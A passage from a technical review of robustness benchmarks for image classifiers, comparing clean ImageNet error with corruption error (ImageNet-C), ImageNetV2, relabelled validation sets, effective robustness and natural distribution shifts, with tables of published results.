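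The method doesn't explain the disagreement with the earlier study either, because Fang and colleagues found the same strong correlation as before when they ran their own procedure on CIFAR-10. Their explanation is that web datasets resemble one another, so whatever helps on one helps on the rest. The choice of score also affects the result. On melanoma, the correlation with clean accuracy was stronger when they scored models by accuracy instead of the competition's metric.

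Fang and colleagues also found that, on every practical dataset except the satellite images, a network's average score on the other datasets helped to predict its score, even after they accounted for clean accuracy. So clean error does not fully measure some general ability, but that ability may not be corruption robustness. They also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with AugMix, a data augmentation method that Hendrycks and others designed to make networks more robust. AugMix raised the network's clean accuracy but did not help on the camera-trap and eye-disease tasks.

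*A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models* (October 2026), a small study, compares networks on eight tasks. It reports that clean accuracy still largely determines how well they do, although the correlation is weak or even negative on some of the tasks.

### New photographs, same ranking

A more direct test than transfer to a new task is to keep the task and change only the photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNetV2 from 10,000 new Flickr images from about the same years, following the original procedure as closely as they could. When they tested dozens of existing networks on the new images, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the networks' ranking hardly changed.

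| Network | Original accuracy (%) | ImageNetV2 accuracy (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet Large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet Large | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

The drop in accuracy on a new test set depends heavily on which images are chosen. Recht and colleagues built three versions of theirs, which differed in how readily paid online workers had recognised the labelled object. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the hardest version, 3.2 points lower on the middle one and 2.1 points higher on the easiest. That 14-point range is about as wide as the gap between the best and worst of nearly all the networks since AlexNet. Clean error is therefore a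 poor guide to a network's error rate on someone else's photographs, though it is a good guide to which of two networks will make fewer mistakes on them.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. Suppose that each image has a difficulty, normally distributed with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², and that a network's chance of getting an image right depends only on its skill *s* minus that difficulty. Its accuracy on the test set is then

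$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Undoing Φ, which statisticians call a probit transform, leaves an expression that rises in a straight line with *s*. Harder images change the line's slope and height but not the order of the networks on it. The model is only an illustration, as Recht and colleagues stress, but it shows what the defence of clean error assumes, namely that one number sums up a network's skill. Corruption error adds information only if coping with blur or noise is partly a separate skill.

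### Where the line fails

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely such linear relationships hold. They trained about 3,000 models, including old methods such as nearest neighbours, on several datasets and compared each model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data after a probit transform. For ImageNet, they enlarged the 204-model testbed of Taori and colleagues. Across 219 models, clean accuracy explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2. The fit was almost as good for satellite images from later years (98%) and somewhat looser for wildlife photographs from new camera locations (88% for networks pretrained on ImageNet).

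Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. If this held everywhere, the best way to choose a network for unfamiliar photographs would be to pick the one with the lowest clean error.

The linear relationship between clean accuracy and accuracy on shifted data does not hold for every shift, and some of the exceptions are corruptions. On the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, the fit was 99% for fog and 94% for brightness, and it was also good for snow, frost, defocus blur and elastic transformation. For Gaussian noise it was 44%. Miller and colleagues suggest that the cause is the structure of the noise. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, whereas Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently. When they added noise with the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, the fit rose to 93%.

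Their mathematical model supports the same conclusion. It represents two classes of data as clouds of points with a flat boundary between them. If a shift in the data shrinks or widens the clouds equally in all directions, the classifiers' accuracies before and after the shift fall on a straight line. If the shift changes the clouds' shape, some classifiers lose much more accuracy than others, and accuracy on the original data no longer predicts which ones.

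For many corruptions, clean and corrupted accuracy follow a linear trend more closely on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C. This strengthens the case for clean error, though Miller and colleagues could not explain the difference.

The worst failure was on slides of breast cancer tissue. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals ranged from 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread. Miller and colleagues conclude that researchers should not work only on accuracy for familiar data.

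Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data can even be negatively correlated. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features in the data can be enough to cause this. Roughly, a model can use the irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels, and those features then cause errors when the data changes. The paper proves a version of this for simple linear classifiers.

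### A simple public score

Clean error is also easy to check, because everyone computes one percentage on the same images. A corruption score involves more decisions, such as which reference network to divide by and whether to use the saved JPEG files. The biggest decision is which corruptions to include. Averaging ResNet-50's published corruption errors within each group gives 82 for noise, 81 for blur, 78 for digital corruptions and 69 for weather. A benchmark made only of weather effects would have made ResNet-50 look 13 points better than one made only of noise, a larger gap than the 8.5 points between ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50. Hendrycks and Dietterich fixed their list in advance, so researchers who follow the rules get comparable scores, but they could have chosen a different list.

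Researchers can tune their networks to a public test set, and by 2019 they had been doing so with the ImageNet validation images for most of a decade. If this had inflated the scores, the newest networks should have lost the most accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer test set. Recht and colleagues found instead that more accurate networks lost less, with each extra point of accuracy on the old images corresponding to 1.11 points on the new ones. They could not rule out that tuning had inflated every network's score equally, but that would not change the ranking.

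Clean top-1 error is simple only up to a point because, like mCE, it depends on how an architecture is trained. Wang and colleagues' improved ResNet-50 is an example.

### Wrong and incomplete labels

ImageNet gives each image a single label, which often came from the search query that found the image. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) describes three resulting problems. Many images show several objects that deserve a label. The original workers judged one proposed label at a time, so they could accept "passenger car" for a school bus. Some classes are duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

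Beyer and colleagues collected new labels, called ReaL. A set of models proposed labels for each image, and five people judged the proposals wherever the models disagreed with the original label. An image can have several ReaL labels, and any of them counts as correct.

Progress looks slower on the ReaL labels. Among the less accurate half of the models, each extra point of accuracy on the original labels corresponded to 0.86 points on ReaL, and among the more accurate half to only 0.51. Noisy Student, one of the best models of 2020, scored 0.8 points higher than BiT-L on the original labels (88.4% against 87.6%), but both scored 90.5% on ReaL.

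Some of the missing progress is skill at guessing how ImageNet labels its images. Most pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that recognised everything and named one of the objects at random would match the ImageNet label about 30% of the time, but Noisy Student matched it 71% of the time. It had learned which object the label tends to name. This lowers clean error without improving recognition.

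The training images have the same kind of faults. Beyer and colleagues used a strong model to remove images whose labels looked wrong, about 10% of the training set. ImageNet therefore has the wrong labels that Sanyal and colleagues' result requires, although the nearly linear relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 suggests that these labels have not reversed the ranking of models on ImageNetV2.

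The latest relabelling is the most thorough. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators, gave them model predictions as suggestions and covered all 50,000 validation images. They judge about 12% of the original labels to be incorrect. A third of the images have more than one valid label, and 3.8% show nothing from the 1,000 classes.

Even these figures depend on the labelling rules. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) describes an earlier stage of the project, covering 625 classes, in which annotators found several valid labels on roughly 40% of the images. At that stage, they labelled every object they could find. They later labelled only objects that stand out at first sight, because including tiny ones made the result depend on how hard each person looked.

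The new labels also reorder models that are close together. EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network, leads the larger of two SigLIP 2 models by 0.3 points on the old labels but trails it by 0.8 on the new ones. SigLIP 2 was trained on images and captions from the web, so it had less exposure to ImageNet's labelling conventions. The new labels change scores most for general-purpose chatbots, with the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rising from 72.5% to 77.6%. On this evidence, a difference of less than a point in clean error means little, especially between models trained in different ways.

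### How much of the remaining error is genuine

The most accurate of the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested is EVA-02, a large Transformer. Its clean top-1 error is 8.7% (91.3% accuracy) on the 48,114 images that show at least one valid class. Accuracy with fixed features is a little lower. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% as a record for that method, though *DINOv3* had listed a model with the same score in 2025. Progress at the top has been slow, since the largest models already passed 90% accuracy in 2022.

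EVA-02 scores almost the same on the new labels as on the old ones, 91.38% against 91.33%. This doesn't show that the old labels were good enough, because many predictions counted as wrong under one set of labels are counted as right under the other. Volkov and colleagues publish EVA-02's accuracy separately for images on which the annotators accepted the old label and for those on which they rejected it. The error counts below are calculated from those figures.

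| Images | Number | EVA-02's errors on the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Old label accepted | 43,964 | 1,394 (3.2%) |
| Old label rejected | 4,150 | 2,754 (66%) |
| All | 48,114 | 4,148 (8.6%) |

Two-thirds of the errors fall on the small group of images with rejected labels. The old and new totals are so close that EVA-02 must have given the rejected label on at least 1,370 of those images, and the old test counted these answers as correct.

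The roughly 4,170 errors on the old labels divide in the same way. A third are genuine mistakes on images whose label the annotators accepted. At least another third are correct answers wrongly counted as mistakes under the old labels. In the rest, at most a third, EVA-02's answer matches neither the old label nor the new ones. By the new labels, then, between 3 and 6 points of the 8.7% are genuine error.

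Measured error is lower when any valid label for an image counts as correct. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined a Transformer with 3 billion parameters and a clean error of 10.5%. On about 20,000 validation images for which earlier researchers had recorded several valid labels, the model made 676 apparent mistakes, an error of 3.7%. Five reviewers looked at every mistake, sometimes searching the web to identify an object, and judged 298 to be correct answers, unclear cases or problems with the label. The remaining 378 gave an error of 2.1%.

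About 41% of those 378 mistakes, or less than 1% of the images, were major, meaning that a person who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong. Most of the others confused similar things, such as two breeds of large white dog.

This figure is probably too low, because the reviewers checked only answers marked wrong, and the EVA-02 calculation shows that some answers marked right are also errors. But Volkov and colleagues' annotators were not experts on animals, so some of the mistakes they found may be their own. The best models seem to be clearly wrong on roughly 2% to 3% of the images. For several more points of clean error, whether the model is wrong depends on who wrote the labels.

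Label errors also affect corruption error. ImageNet-C keeps the original label for all 75 corrupted versions of an image, so one wrong label can count against a good model up to 75 times.

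## The case for separating robustness from accuracy

Networks that do well on clean photographs usually do well on damaged ones too. Some researchers see this as a reason to keep using clean error, and others look for networks that break the pattern. Taori and colleagues argue that a score on any altered or unfamiliar test set mixes general skill at recognising objects with the ability to cope with the change, and that only the second should count as robustness. In their view, a measure of robustness should therefore count only the performance that clean accuracy doesn't explain.

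Taori and colleagues give an example with two networks. The first classifies 80% of the standard test images correctly and 75% of the shifted ones, and the second classifies 90% and 76%. The second is one point more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops 14 points under the shift while the first's drops only 5, so they call the first more robust. The second is still the better choice for classifying shifted photographs. The distinction matters more to researchers who want to know whether a new training method helps against the shift or just makes the network more accurate overall.

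### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues tested this idea on 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions, which produced about a billion predictions. They sorted the networks into three groups. The first group contained standard networks, trained only on the usual ImageNet images with no technique for improving robustness. The second group used a technique meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training or unusual data augmentation. The third group had trained on much more data, up to a billion Instagram images.

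They call their measure effective robustness and write it as ρ. It takes four steps:

1. Plot each network as a point, with its accuracy on the standard test set (acc₁) on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the shifted set (acc₂) on the vertical axis.
2. Rescale both axes with the logit function, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), where *a* is the accuracy. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%.
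3. Fit a straight line to the standard networks only. For any clean accuracy *x*, the line gives the shifted accuracy β(*x*) that one would expect of an ordinary network.
4. Subtract this expected accuracy from the actual one.

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x)=w\,\operatorname{logit}(x)+b,\qquad \rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

The constants *w* and *b* come from the fit. A network on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is. Taori and colleagues tried several scales and chose the logit scale because it gave the straightest lines.

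### How much of corruption accuracy clean accuracy explains

For nearly every network, Taori and colleagues publish the clean accuracy and the average accuracy under corruption. The average covers 38 conditions: all 19 of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption types as saved files, 18 of them again as corruptions applied in memory, and a conversion to greyscale. It is therefore not the same as accuracy on the 15 types of ImageNet-C. The paper plots the line for corruptions without giving its equation, but fitting one to the roughly 80 standard networks in the published figures gives approximately

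$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x)=1.41\,\operatorname{logit}(x)-1.85$$

Taori and colleagues report effective robustness under corruption of 14.2, 13.2 and 13.3 points for three networks. The equation gives 14.3, 13.2 and 13.3, so it must be very close to their original line.

Clean accuracy accounts for about 92% of the variation in corruption accuracy among these standard networks (on the logit scale). This relationship is strong but much looser than the one for ImageNetV2, the repeat of the ImageNet test set, where the fit is almost perfect and standard networks are at most about one point from the fitted line. On corrupted images, a typical network is about three points from the line.

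The 92% also depends on including very weak networks such as AlexNet and SqueezeNet. Among the 30 or so standard networks with a clean accuracy between 76% and 80%, clean accuracy explains a little under half of the variation. So it explains most of the progress since AlexNet but much less of the difference between networks that someone might be choosing between. For example, a ResNeXt-101 and a modified ResNet-50 both have a clean accuracy of 79.0%, but the ResNeXt-101 classifies 52.1% of the corrupted images correctly and the ResNet-50 only 43.3%.

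Adjusting a ResNet-50 to work at a different image resolution raised its clean accuracy from 77.0% to 79.0% but lowered its corruption accuracy from 44.7% to 43.3%. This change would look like progress to someone who measured only clean error.

### Relative robustness, and why a method needs both

A high effective robustness does not make a method useful. A method can make a network so much worse on clean images that the line expects very little of it, and the network then beats this low expectation. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, written τ. It is the change in shifted accuracy that a method produces in a given network:

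$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

Here *f* is the original network and *f′* is the same network with the method applied. Despite the similar name, τ is a different measure from Hendrycks and Dietterich's relative mCE. Relative mCE compares a network's rise in error with AlexNet's, while τ compares two versions of one network and ignores clean accuracy. Higher values of τ are better, as are lower values of relative mCE.

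The table gives both measures for variants of ResNet-50. The accuracies come from Taori and colleagues, and ρ comes from the line above. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| ResNet-50 variant | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 41.6 | −3.0 | – |
| Wider layers | 78.5 | 46.2 | −3.0 | +4.6 |
| Adversarially trained | 57.9 | 31.8 | +12.1 | −9.8 |
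| Trained on four ImageNet-C corruptions | 72.7 | 51.8 | +13.3 | +10.2 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | +14.3 | +16.7 |

Widening the layers raises corruption accuracy by 4.6 points, but the line predicts all of this gain from the higher clean accuracy, so ρ does not change. The adversarially trained network has one of the higher ρ values for corruptions, yet its corruption accuracy is almost ten points lower than the standard network's.

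Only the last two rows are positive on both measures. DeepAugment makes extra training images by passing photographs through an image-processing network whose internal values have been distorted. Combined with AugMix, it lowers clean accuracy by 0.3 points but gains nearly 17 points under corruption. No difference in clean accuracy could explain this gain, so corruption error captures a real improvement that clean error misses.

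The network trained on four of the test corruptions has almost the same ρ, though its training breaks the spirit of the benchmark's rules. Taori and colleagues also found that networks trained on particular corruptions mostly became robust only to those. Effective robustness doesn't show where the extra accuracy came from, so Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule against training on the test corruptions is still necessary.

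A more basic objection is that the subtraction may remove some of the improvement that Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure. Taori and colleagues treat clean accuracy as a confounder, a separate factor that distorts the comparison, but better internal features would presumably improve accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. If every new network landed exactly on the line, ρ would stay at zero even as the networks made fewer and fewer mistakes on corrupted images. Effective robustness is a good way to judge a method that claims to add robustness, but a poor measure of overall progress.

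### The 2019 architectures again

Hendrycks and Dietterich compared ResNeXt-50 and DenseNet-161 with other networks one pair at a time and did not calculate the mCE to expect at a given clean error. Their scores can be used for a rough estimate. ResNet-18 has a clean error of 30.2% and an mCE of 84.7, and ResNet-50 has 23.9% and 76.7. On a line through these two results, mCE falls 1.27 points for each one-point drop in clean error, which predicts an mCE of about 75 at a clean error of 22.9%. ResNeXt-50 scored 68.2 and DenseNet-161 scored 66.4, about 7 and 9 points better than predicted.

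A line through two points is weak evidence because it always fits both exactly, so it can't show how far a typical network falls from it. The prediction also lies slightly outside the range of the two networks, and each network's result comes from a single training run. The line used earlier, through all seven older networks, predicts an mCE of about 79 instead of 75, which makes both advantages about 4 points larger.

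The testbed allows a better check, because it contains all four networks and many more to fit the line to.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Expected from the line (%) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 21.6 | 18.5 | +3.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 35.0 | 33.8 | +1.2 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 74.2 | 37.9 | 41.1 | −3.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 43.5 | 41.4 | +2.1 |
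| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 41.6 | 44.6 | −3.0 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 49.4 | 46.6 | +2.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6 | 45.6 | 47.5 | −2.0 |

ResNeXt-50 is now below the line, and only one point better than ResNet-50 relative to it. The testbed's copy has a clean error of 22.4%, while the one Hendrycks and Dietterich tested had 22.9%, so they are probably different copies, and different training may explain part of the change. The DenseNets keep an advantage. They are two to three points above the line, and five to six points better than ResNet-50 relative to it.

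ResNet-50 is three points below the line, so the 2019 comparison started from a network that was unusually weak for its accuracy. Whether ResNeXt-50 counts as robust for its accuracy depends on which networks the line is fitted to. With a line through only the testbed's ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50 would have an effective robustness of +2.2 instead of −2.0, and DenseNet-161 would have +6.6 instead of +2.8.

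Taori and colleagues conclude that changing the architecture does not substantially improve robustness beyond the effect of higher accuracy. For most of the architectures that Hendrycks and Dietterich praised, the testbed supports this conclusion better than it supports their 2019 claim. The conclusion is slightly overstated for corruptions, though, because a gap of five or six points remains between DenseNet-161 and ResNet-50 after accounting for accuracy.

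### What is wrong with relative mCE

Hendrycks and Dietterich had already tried to separate robustness from accuracy with relative mCE, their score for the rise in error under corruption. Wang and colleagues list it beside mCE as a basic metric and treat a lower value as a sign of greater robustness, which can be badly misleading.

A program that answers "goldfish" for every image is wrong on 99.9% of both clean and corrupted images, since one class in a thousand is goldfish. Corruption never raises its error, so its relative mCE is zero, the same as that of a network unaffected by corruption. Its mCE, however, is about 129, worse than that of any real network in the 2019 paper. The same effect gives weak networks a milder advantage on relative mCE.

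This advantage can be large. Under impulse noise, AlexNet's error rises from 43.5% to 92.3%, which is 48.8 of a possible 56.5 points. ResNet-50's error rises from 23.9% to 76.6%, which is 52.7 of a possible 76.1 points. AlexNet loses 86% of its clean accuracy and ResNet-50 loses 69%, yet ResNet-50 gets the worse relative score, 107 against 100.

Among stronger networks, the bias is in the opposite direction. Near ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional point of clean accuracy comes with about 1.9 points of corruption accuracy on the testbed's line, so the gap between the two narrows as networks improve. A network on the line with AlexNet's clean accuracy loses 38 points under corruption, and one with 85% clean accuracy loses 21. Because relative mCE subtracts clean error one for one, it would show this difference as a large gain in robustness, even though both networks are exactly as robust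 as their clean accuracy predicts.

Relative mCE also gives mild corruptions too much weight. It divides a network's rise in error on each corruption type by AlexNet's, which is only 13.0 points for brightness and 17.2 for JPEG compression. One extra point of error therefore adds 7.7 points to a network's relative corruption error on brightness, but only 2.0 on impulse noise. In the ordinary corruption error, it adds 1.8 on brightness and 1.1 on impulse noise. The effect is clearest for SqueezeNet, whose relative corruption error of 229 on JPEG compression raises its relative mCE from about 110 to 118.

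The rise in error can still be useful, for example to a hospital that knows its scanner is noisy and wants to know how many more mistakes to expect. But relative mCE is a misleading way to rank networks by robustness unless they have similar clean error. The 2019 comparison of ResNet-50 (105.0) with ResNeXt-50 (88.6) meets that condition, while the comparison with AlexNet doesn't.

### Newer networks and the same line

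Another common correction is to divide corruption accuracy by clean accuracy, which gives the share of its accuracy that a network keeps under corruption. Hesse and colleagues do this in their 2025 study of 326 models. On this measure, ResNet-50 keeps 51% of its accuracy and would count as clearly more robust than AlexNet, which keeps 37% by Hendrycks and Dietterich's figures. Relative mCE ranks AlexNet as the more robust of the two.

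Dividing by clean accuracy doesn't remove its effect either. Across the 326 models, Hesse and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.62 between clean accuracy and the share of it that a network keeps. This roughly matches the testbed's line, on which a network keeps 33% of its accuracy at AlexNet's level, 59% at ResNet-50's and 76% at a clean accuracy of 85%. The correlation still leaves plenty of room for other influences, such as architecture, since convolutional networks and Transformers of equal clean accuracy keep different shares.

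Hesse and colleagues also found that networks trained on the larger ImageNet-21k keep more of their accuracy under corruption than networks trained on the usual ImageNet images. The average share kept rose from 67% to 71% for convolutional networks and from 69% to 75% for Transformers. Clean accuracy also rose, by two and three points respectively, and on the testbed's line these gains alone would increase the share by four and six points. In this comparison, more data seems to have improved clean accuracy without adding any robustness to corruption beyond what that improvement would bring.

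The line was fitted to networks from 2020 and earlier, but it also works surprisingly well for the five models that Hesse and colleagues rank highest. The corruption accuracies below come from multiplying their rounded figures for clean accuracy and the share of it kept under corruption.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Expected from the line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-B | 88 | 71 | 72 |
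| ConvNeXtV2-B | 87 | 69 | 70 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 86 | 66 | 67 |
| Hiera-B-Plus | 85 | 66 | 64 |
| Hiera-B | 85 | 65 | 64 |

These models include Transformers and convolutional networks, all trained with semi-supervised or self-supervised methods, which use unlabeled images. None is more than two points from the line. The comparison is approximate, because a rounding error of half a point in clean accuracy shifts the prediction by more than a point, and the two studies average over different corruptions. For ResNet-50, the average in Hesse and colleagues' test is about three points lower than in the testbed, so the newer models may be slightly above the line. Even so, five years of new architectures and training methods seem to have raised corruption accuracy mostly by raising clean accuracy.

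CLIP-L/14, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images, is a clear exception. It classifies a photograph by choosing the class name that fits it best. Its clean accuracy is 76%, the same as ResNet-50's, but it retains 76% of that accuracy under corruption, compared with 51% for ResNet-50. Its corruption accuracy is therefore about 58%, about 13 points above the line.

### Models trained on different data

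The 13 points may not all be robustness. Effective robustness assumes that clean ImageNet accuracy is a fair measure of a network's general skill. That is reasonable for networks trained on ImageNet, but CLIP trained on other images and never learned ImageNet's labelling conventions. If ImageNet accuracy understates CLIP's skill, the line's prediction for it is too low, and the shortfall is counted as robustness.

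Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that models can look more robust when the clean test is unlike their training data. They compared 36 networks trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP-style models trained on YFCC, a collection of 15 million captioned images, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. With ImageNet as the clean test, the YFCC models had higher effective robustness. The result reversed when Shi and colleagues used a second clean test, built from YFCC images and labelled automatically by matching captions to class names.

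Their solution is to use both clean tests together. Instead of a line, they fit a plane that predicts shifted accuracy from the two clean accuracies *x* and *y*:

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x,y)=w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b$$

Effective robustness is again actual accuracy minus predicted accuracy. To fit the plane well, Shi and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of the two datasets in different proportions. They repeated the work with LAION, another collection of captioned web images, and averaged the results over four natural shifts.

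| Models trained on | Effective robustness, ImageNet as the only clean test | Effective robustness, both clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | +2.6 | +0.8 |
| LAION | +6.0 | 0.0 |

The plane also gave better predictions. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, the single line explained only 22% of the variation among the ImageNet and LAION models, while the plane explained 98%. Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP-style models are no more robust than ordinary classifiers once all the relevant accuracies are accounted for. But two ready-made CLIP models trained on LAION, which were not used to fit the plane, still beat its prediction on ImageNet-R by 7.5 points. That is a large advantage, though much smaller than the 39.8 points by which they beat the line's prediction.

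Shi and colleagues tested only natural shifts, so their result doesn't settle how robust CLIP is to corruption. They also note that the straight-line relationship can fail on some corruptions, and the method makes sense only where that relationship holds. The method needs a clean test set drawn from each model's training data. OpenAI has not released CLIP-L/14's training images, so outside researchers cannot work out how much of the model's 13-point advantage under corruption would remain after the correction.

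## Does corruption robustness carry over to unaltered photographs?

Software produced all the corruptions in ImageNet-C, but users want networks that can cope with photographs that are blurred, badly lit or unfamiliar. Corruption error is a much better measure of progress if networks with low corruption error also do well on such photographs. Since late 2019, when an early version of Taori and colleagues' paper appeared, researchers have argued about whether they do.

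### Corruptions against new photographs

Taori and colleagues calculated each network's effective robustness (its accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts) under corruption and on several sets of unaltered images, then measured the correlation between the two. They excluded standard networks from this correlation, leaving those with a robustness technique or extra training data.

| Natural test set | Correlation with effective robustness to corruptions |
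|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (video frames) | 0.61 |
| YTBB-Robust (video frames) | 0.52 |

A network that was unusually good on corrupted images was hardly more likely than others to be unusually good on ImageNetV2. The correlation between performance under adversarial attacks and performance on ImageNetV2, measured in the same way, was −0.05. Taori and colleagues concluded that an average over many corruptions is not a general measure of robustness.

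The correlation for ImageNetV2 is low partly because clean accuracy almost completely determines accuracy on ImageNetV2, which leaves little else to predict. Even the best of the networks trained on extra data beat the line by only 2.1 points. With 10,000 test images, chance alone shifts a score by about half a point, which would weaken any correlation. Corruption error still has little to add to clean accuracy on such photographs.

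Results on video frames support ImageNet-C more strongly. Taori and colleagues examined corruptions individually and found that Gaussian and defocus blur best predicted effective robustness on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, with correlations of about 0.66. This is probably because frames from moving cameras are slightly blurred, although reviewers had removed sequences in which the object was very blurry. Training on JPEG compression also raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on YTBB-Robust by 6.3 points. However, the two video sets are small, with 1,109 and 2,530 images, and the methods that helped on YTBB-Robust did not consistently help on the other natural sets.

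On ImageNetV2, the saved-file versions of brightness and saturation had correlations of 0.56 and 0.55, while Gaussian noise had 0.08. An equally weighted average of all corruptions hides such differences. But a high correlation doesn't mean that training on the corruption will help. One network trained on saturation changes lost 1 point of accuracy under them, while an ordinary network lost 12. When the test used the worst of several neighbouring video frames, the saturation-trained network lost 18 points and the ordinary one lost 19.

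### Four new test sets

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) challenged the early version of Taori and colleagues' paper in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, where they built four test sets and used them to compare training methods and architectures.

- **Real Blurry Images** has 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, covering 100 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks and colleagues found them by searching for a class name together with the word "blurry".
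- **ImageNet-R** has 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, embroidery, toys and tattoos. The original ImageNet instructions had excluded such images. Paid online workers and then graduate students checked the labels.
- **StreetView StoreFronts** has shop fronts of 20 types of business, cut from Google Street View. The training set is 200,000 images taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a new camera system. Each of the four shifted test sets changes one thing: an older camera, the year 2017, the year 2018, or France as the country.
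- **DeepFashion Remixed** has 48,000 training photographs of clothes. Its eight shifted test sets vary the size of the garment, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint and the zoom.

The table gives results for the two sets that use ImageNet classes. Every network except ResNet-152 is a ResNet-50 with one change. All columns except mCE are error rates in percent, and the synthetic blur column is the average over the four blur types in ImageNet-C.

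| Network | Clean error | mCE | Synthetic blur | Real Blurry Images | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 65 | 58.7 | 63.9 |
| Trained with speckle noise | 24.2 | 68.3 | 62 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| Self-attention layers (CBAM) | 22.4 | 70.0 | 62 | 56.5 | 63.2 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 22.4 | 65.8 | 59 | 54.8 | 62.8 |
| Trained on images in artistic styles | 25.4 | 69.3 | 61 | 56.7 | 58.5 |
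| AugMix | 22.5 | 65.3 | 54 | 54.4 | 58.9 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 60.4 | 55 | 54.2 | 57.8 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 24.2 | 53.6 | 45 | 51.7 | 53.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7 | 69.3 | 58 | 54.3 | 58.7 |
| Adversarially trained | 46.2 | 94.0 | 74 | 71.6 | 68.6 |

#### Real blur

The evidence that robustness on ImageNet-C carries over to unaltered photographs is strongest for blur. Every method that reduced error on ImageNet-C also reduced it on Real Blurry Images. Calculated from the published figures, error on real blur has a correlation of 0.94 with error on synthetic blur but only 0.25 with clean error. DeepAugment with AugMix, for example, has a slightly higher clean error than the plain ResNet-50, but its error on real blurry photographs is 7.0 points lower. The correlations exclude the adversarially trained network, whose very high error would dominate the calculation.

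The gains are much smaller on real photographs, however. The same network improved by 20 points on synthetic blur, almost three times its gain on real blur. Across the nine networks, each point gained on synthetic blur corresponds to about a third of a point on real blur. With only 1,000 photographs, each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the test cannot reliably rank the networks in the middle of the table.

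#### Renditions

Training with DeepAugment and AugMix lowered the network's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%. This gain cannot come from higher clean accuracy, because the error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes was 8.0% with these methods and 7.9% without them.

mCE is a looser guide here than on blur. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k and training with AugMix give almost the same mCE (65.8 and 65.3), but AugMix makes 3.9 points fewer mistakes on ImageNet-R. Hendrycks and colleagues explain the difference by texture. Networks trained on photographs rely heavily on surface texture, which a drawing or an embroidered version of an object lacks, and methods that distort texture during training reduce this reliance.

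Results for a larger network, ResNeXt-101, show that mCE can be a misleading guide to error on ImageNet-R. With DeepAugment and AugMix, the network has an mCE of 44.5 and an ImageNet-R error of 47.9%. With pretraining on a billion Instagram images, it has a worse mCE, 51.7, but about half the ImageNet-R error, 24.2%. Instagram is full of drawings and other artwork, so the lower error may be due to renditions among the pretraining images.

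#### Shop fronts and clothes

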